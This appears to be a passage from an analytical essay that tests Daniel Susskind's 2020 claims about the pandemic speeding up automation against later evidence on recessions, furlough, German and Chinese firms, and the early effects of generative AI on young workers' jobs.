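Susskind still argues for a larger state, but he no longer seems to rely on the pandemic to make the case. He gave a guest lecture at Stanford University in 2024, which Recall summarized automatically in *Stanford ECON295/CS323 I 2024 I A World Without Work, Daniel Susskind* (2024). According to the summary, he again called the pandemic a glimpse of a world with less work, but he was talking about how people looked for purpose in baking and DIY. He argued for a larger state separately, because wages might become a less effective way to distribute income, and said that governments might need to tax assets or technology to pay for a basic income. The summary also mentions a danger he had not raised in the preface, that people who live on a basic income could lose their bargaining power and come to depend on the goodwill of the state.

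In a lecture at Gresham College in London on 20 April 2026, Susskind did not mention the pandemic, furlough or the Big State. He described the distribution problem much as he had in 2020, and he now listed contribution as a separate problem, alongside distribution, power and meaning. As evidence that a world with less work was possible, he cited the money and talent going into artificial intelligence and technology companies' claims that within a decade they will build systems that can outperform people at every economically useful task. He still expected frictional unemployment to be the main problem for now, and said education was the best response to it.

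His latest book, *What Should My Children Do?*, published in September 2026, also has a practical aim. Leigh Bureau, his speakers' agency, describes it as a guide for parents and anyone thinking about their career. He has not publicly withdrawn his claim that the pandemic proved the need for a Big State, but he did not repeat it in either lecture.

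## Whether the pandemic would speed up automation

In the preface, Susskind wrote that the pandemic was "probably hastening the arrival" of a world with more automation. He gave four reasons: firms cut automatable jobs in recessions, machines do not catch viruses, wage support would end, and people had grown more comfortable with technology at work.

### Recessions and routine jobs

Susskind's evidence on recessions is mainly American. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Jaimovich and Siu (2012) studied jobs made up mostly of routine tasks, such as secretary, bank teller and machine operator. In a later revision, with data up to 2017, they calculated that 88 per cent of the loss of these jobs occurred around recessions.

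To get this figure, they divided the number of people in routine jobs by the population, month by month. The ratio peaked in 1990 and had fallen by 29 log points, or about 25 per cent, by the end of 2017. They then marked a window around each of the three recessions in that period, from six months before the economy peaked to six months after it reached its low point. Those windows cover only about six of the 27 years, but 88 per cent of the fall happened within them.

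The calculation measures when jobs were lost, not when firms bought the machines. A firm might buy software in a good year, find that it needs fewer clerks, and wait for a bad year to dismiss them. The 2020 recession also hit different people. Jaimovich and Siu class bartenders, cleaners and care workers as non-routine. In earlier recessions such occupations lost few jobs or soon recovered them, but in 2020 bartenders lost work because governments closed the bars.

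Susskind concedes in an endnote that the pattern may be weaker outside North America. Graetz and Michaels (2016) went further in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, which compared recoveries before and after 1985 using 71 recessions in 17 developed countries. Their American results broadly matched those of Jaimovich and Siu. In the developed countries as a whole, output recovered more slowly after 1985, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly, and industries with many routine tasks fared no worse than before. They concluded that technology was not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States. This does not quite refute Susskind, who was writing about job losses in downturns, and Graetz and Michaels did find some suggestive evidence that recessions had become worse for middle-skilled workers.

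### Infection and the end of furlough

The second reason was specific to the pandemic. A machine does not infect customers, fall ill or need to isolate, which gave employers a new motive to automate. Susskind cited a survey by the consulting firm EY in which 41 per cent of business executives said they were investing to speed up automation. EY published the survey on 30 March 2020, too early to show much about what firms went on to do.

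Susskind thought that government support was weakening the incentive to automate, and that this incentive would grow stronger once the support ended. Furlough certainly discouraged employers from dismissing people, since an idle employee cost them little. It is less clear that the scheme discouraged them from using machines, because at first it paid only for employees who did no work for the firm.

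Suppose a warehouse pays a packer £2,000 a month. If the packer is on furlough, the state pays £1,600, but the packer does no work. If the warehouse needs the packer at work, it must pay the full £2,000, so replacing the packer with a machine would save as much as it would without the scheme. Flexible furlough did not change this, because the state still paid only for the hours people did not work.

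The scheme may have delayed automation indirectly. A firm whose trained staff are waiting at home can reopen as before, without having to reconsider how to do the work as it would if it had dismissed them.

### Remote work and resistance to technology

Susskind's fourth reason was cultural. Whether an employer automates a task depends partly on whether people accept a machine doing it, and he thought the crisis had weakened any bias against technology. He cited a poll in which a third of British people said they had become more confident in using technology.

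He considered culture the main barrier in the professions. In his April blog post for Oxford University Press, he noted that eBay's online system already resolved 60 million disputes a year, 40 times the number of civil claims in England and Wales. Yet lawyers had insisted that court work could never go online, until the pandemic forced it to. In medicine, according to the preface, about 80 per cent of doctors' appointments in England and Wales were face to face before the pandemic, and only about 7 per cent were in April 2020. Susskind expected virtual appointments to last, and thought they would make bolder steps seem less radical, such as diagnosis without a doctor or small civil cases settled without a human judge.

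Telephone appointments do not lead so easily to bolder steps such as automated diagnosis. They still take up a doctor's time, and a patient who is happy with one has not agreed to let a machine make the diagnosis. Susskind had cautioned in the WIRED UK essay that most professionals were only working from home. He still thought that professionals who had seen their old objections collapse would think more radically about their future.

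Remote appointments outlasted the pandemic, but on a smaller scale. By 2024 about two-thirds of GP appointments in England were face to face again, and most of the rest were by telephone. Doctors are also still involved in diagnosis, and not only for cultural reasons. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that the US regulator has cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet the US is short of radiologists. An ageing population needs more scans, and radiologists also check scans against patients' histories, judge how urgent they are and sign the reports.

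### Low-paid workers and the two futures

Susskind thought low-paid, hands-on workers were most at risk. The personal contact and manual work that had long protected their jobs from automation exposed them to the virus in 2020. American workers in the bottom fifth of earners were about four times as likely to lose their jobs at the start of the pandemic as those in the top fifth. Few could work from home. Only 9 per cent of workers who had not finished high school could do their jobs that way, compared with 62 per cent of those with a degree. Susskind noted that many new machines seemed designed to do their work, including ones that stocked shelves, cleaned floors and greeted customers.

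He also saw a danger that city centres would need fewer cleaners, receptionists and baristas if office workers stayed at home, even without more automation. The economists David Autor and Elisabeth Reynolds had made a similar argument in a 2020 essay for Brookings, an American think tank. Susskind accepted that such losses might owe more to the pandemic than to technology. These losses mattered to his argument because people displaced by machines had previously found work in low-paid service jobs.

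How long the danger would last depended partly on a vaccine, and Susskind described two possible futures in the WIRED UK essay. In the "vaccine" future, scientists find a vaccine or treatment within 12 to 18 months, and people return to something closer to their old lives but keep the new ways of working that have served them well. In the "no vaccine" future, governments wind down wage support while the risk of infection remains, and the incentive to automate keeps growing.

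In the preface, Susskind accepted that a vaccine might remove the incentive to automate, but thought the friendlier attitude to technology would probably remain. People might also keep eating out less, shopping online more and avoiding travel, which would leave less work in restaurants, shops and hotels.

Britain began vaccinating people in December 2020, about three months after the essay appeared and nine months before furlough ended. British firms therefore never faced the situation that worried Susskind most, in which they had neither a vaccine nor wage support.

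### The argument that a slump would delay automation

The Economist's *The fear of robots displacing workers has returned*, published in August 2020, argued that lasting unemployment might delay automation by pushing down wages. A machine that costs £22,000 a year and does the work of one person saves money if that person earns £25,000, but not if someone will do the job for £20,000. American slaughterhouses, which often hire from a large pool of low-wage workers, use far less automation than those in parts of northern Europe.

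The Economist also saw little scope for machines to replace many of the workers most exposed to the virus, such as hairdressers and bar staff. It expected automation to speed up in factories and warehouses, but thought the pandemic would "unleash the robots" more widely only if labour became expensive or scarce.

Susskind's argument and The Economist's reply both start from the conditions firms face in a recession. Falling revenue makes firms want to cut their wage bills, while high unemployment lets them hire cheaply. Either effect on automation could dominate in a long slump, but this one turned out to be short.

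### Jobs and wages in 2021 and 2022

American unemployment fell from nearly 15 per cent in April 2020 to about 3.5 per cent in mid-2022, and in early 2022 there were about two vacancies for every unemployed person. In Britain, unemployment kept falling after the furlough scheme ended and was below 4 per cent in 2022. Vacancies there reached a record of about 1.3 million and outnumbered unemployed people for the first time since records began.

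These figures make the British recovery look somewhat better than it was, because many people had left the workforce through illness or early retirement and so did not count as unemployed. Even so, employers who cannot fill their posts are facing the reverse of what Susskind calls structural technological unemployment. The American recovery also differed from the ones behind his argument about recessions. In the three recessions that Jaimovich and Siu studied, American employment kept falling for 17 to 23 months after the economy reached its low point. In 2020 it began to rise as soon as states lifted their first lockdowns.

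Low-paid Americans did better than Susskind had feared. The economists David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that wages grew fastest for the lowest-paid workers after the pandemic, reversing a substantial part of the rise in wage inequality since 1980. They attribute this largely to competition for workers. Young people without degrees in particular became more willing to leave badly paid jobs for better ones.

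This is strong evidence that automation did not leave low-paid workers without jobs in those years. It is weaker evidence about how much automation took place, since employers short of staff and paying higher wages have good reason to buy machines.

### Whether firms automated more

The most direct test is *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis* (Arntz, Böhm et al., 2025), which used a telephone survey of 3,003 German workplaces, most of them interviewed in 2022. Interviewers asked managers about "frontier" technologies, meaning equipment that largely runs itself and is fully integrated into the firm's central IT system, such as smart robots or automated marketing. Managers gave the date of their most important investment since 2016 and, if it came after the pandemic began, said whether the pandemic was the reason for it.

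Investment fell sharply during the pandemic. Before it, more than 6 per cent of firms a year made their main investment in frontier office technology, compared with 3.6 per cent during it. For production technology, the rate fell from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Almost no manager named the pandemic as the reason for investing. When smaller investments are included, about 10 per cent of firms had bought some office technology because of the pandemic, much of it for remote work. Arntz and colleagues estimate that the overall slowdown was equivalent to losing 1.4 years of normal investment.

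They also checked whether harder-hit firms had changed their investment differently, using measures such as local hospital admissions, weeks of forced closure and lost revenue. None of these reliably predicted changes in investment. If fear of infection were driving automation, firms in badly affected areas should have invested more. The survey ended too early to rule out a later surge, but firms that had invested during the pandemic did not have more ambitious plans for the next five years than other firms.

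In *The pandemic push*, Gathmann, Kagerl and colleagues (2024) describe the same period in Germany as a technological push. They counted digital investments of every kind, and Arntz and colleagues report that about half of firms had made one. The results are compatible, because a firm can buy video-conferencing software while postponing the purchase of a robot. Gathmann and colleagues found that firms with extra digital investment kept more of their employees on normal hours, and that low-skilled, medium-skilled and young workers benefited most. Susskind had written in September 2020 that technology was, for the moment, mostly keeping people in work, and in these German firms it protected some of the workers whose jobs he expected it to threaten next.

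The best evidence in his favour comes from China. Jiang and Li, in *COVID-19, Migrants, and Automation in China*, studied factories that depended on migrants from the countryside. Between 2020 and 2022, lockdowns and travel controls cut the supply of these workers by nearly 60 per cent at the peak. Jiang and Li compared patent applications across 2,200 counties and found that robotics patents rose more in counties that had relied more heavily on migrants, while other patents did not change. The effect was concentrated in counties with few local people to replace the migrants. Chinese robot installations also nearly doubled between 2019 and 2022, while installations elsewhere stagnated.

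Susskind had written that a machine does not need to isolate or take time off. Chinese manufacturers had unusually strong reasons to value this, since few other countries restricted movement so severely for three years. But they were responding to a shortage of workers, which The Economist had expected to set off automation, and Jiang and Li rule out social distancing as the explanation.

### Generative AI and jobs in 2026

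Any lasting effect of the pandemic now overlaps with that of generative AI, which spread rapidly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Neither has yet caused mass unemployment in the United States. EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that the US unemployment rate was 4.2 per cent in September 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment.

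Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, analysed records from the American payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in other occupations. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap seems to arise mainly because firms are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, similarly found that American unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations because people there are taking longer to find new jobs.

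The pandemic complicates these comparisons because many firms hired heavily in 2021 and early 2022 and then cut back. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Iscenko and Millet in which job advertisements in occupations highly exposed to AI peaked in spring 2022. That was at least five months before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT cannot have started the decline, although AI may have prolonged it. The same problem affects an estimate that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. Irwin and Brown report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that the researchers who made the estimate list AI, higher interest rates and cuts after the pandemic-era hiring as possible causes.

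Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer the best reason to think that AI is responsible for part of the decline. By November 2022, young workers in exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, so the end of a hiring boom does not fully explain their later losses. The gap kept widening well after interest rates had peaked, from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. But the gap shrinks once the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They describe their results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

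In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used official survey data and found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, whether compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without a degree. They found some evidence that graduates' unemployment was related to how far an occupation allows remote work. If that holds up, the spread of home working since 2020 may be making it harder for graduates to start a career, even without automation.

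In 2020, Susskind feared most for people in shops, restaurants and warehouses, because they could not do their jobs from home. The clearest signs of harm in 2026, however, are among young people looking for office work.
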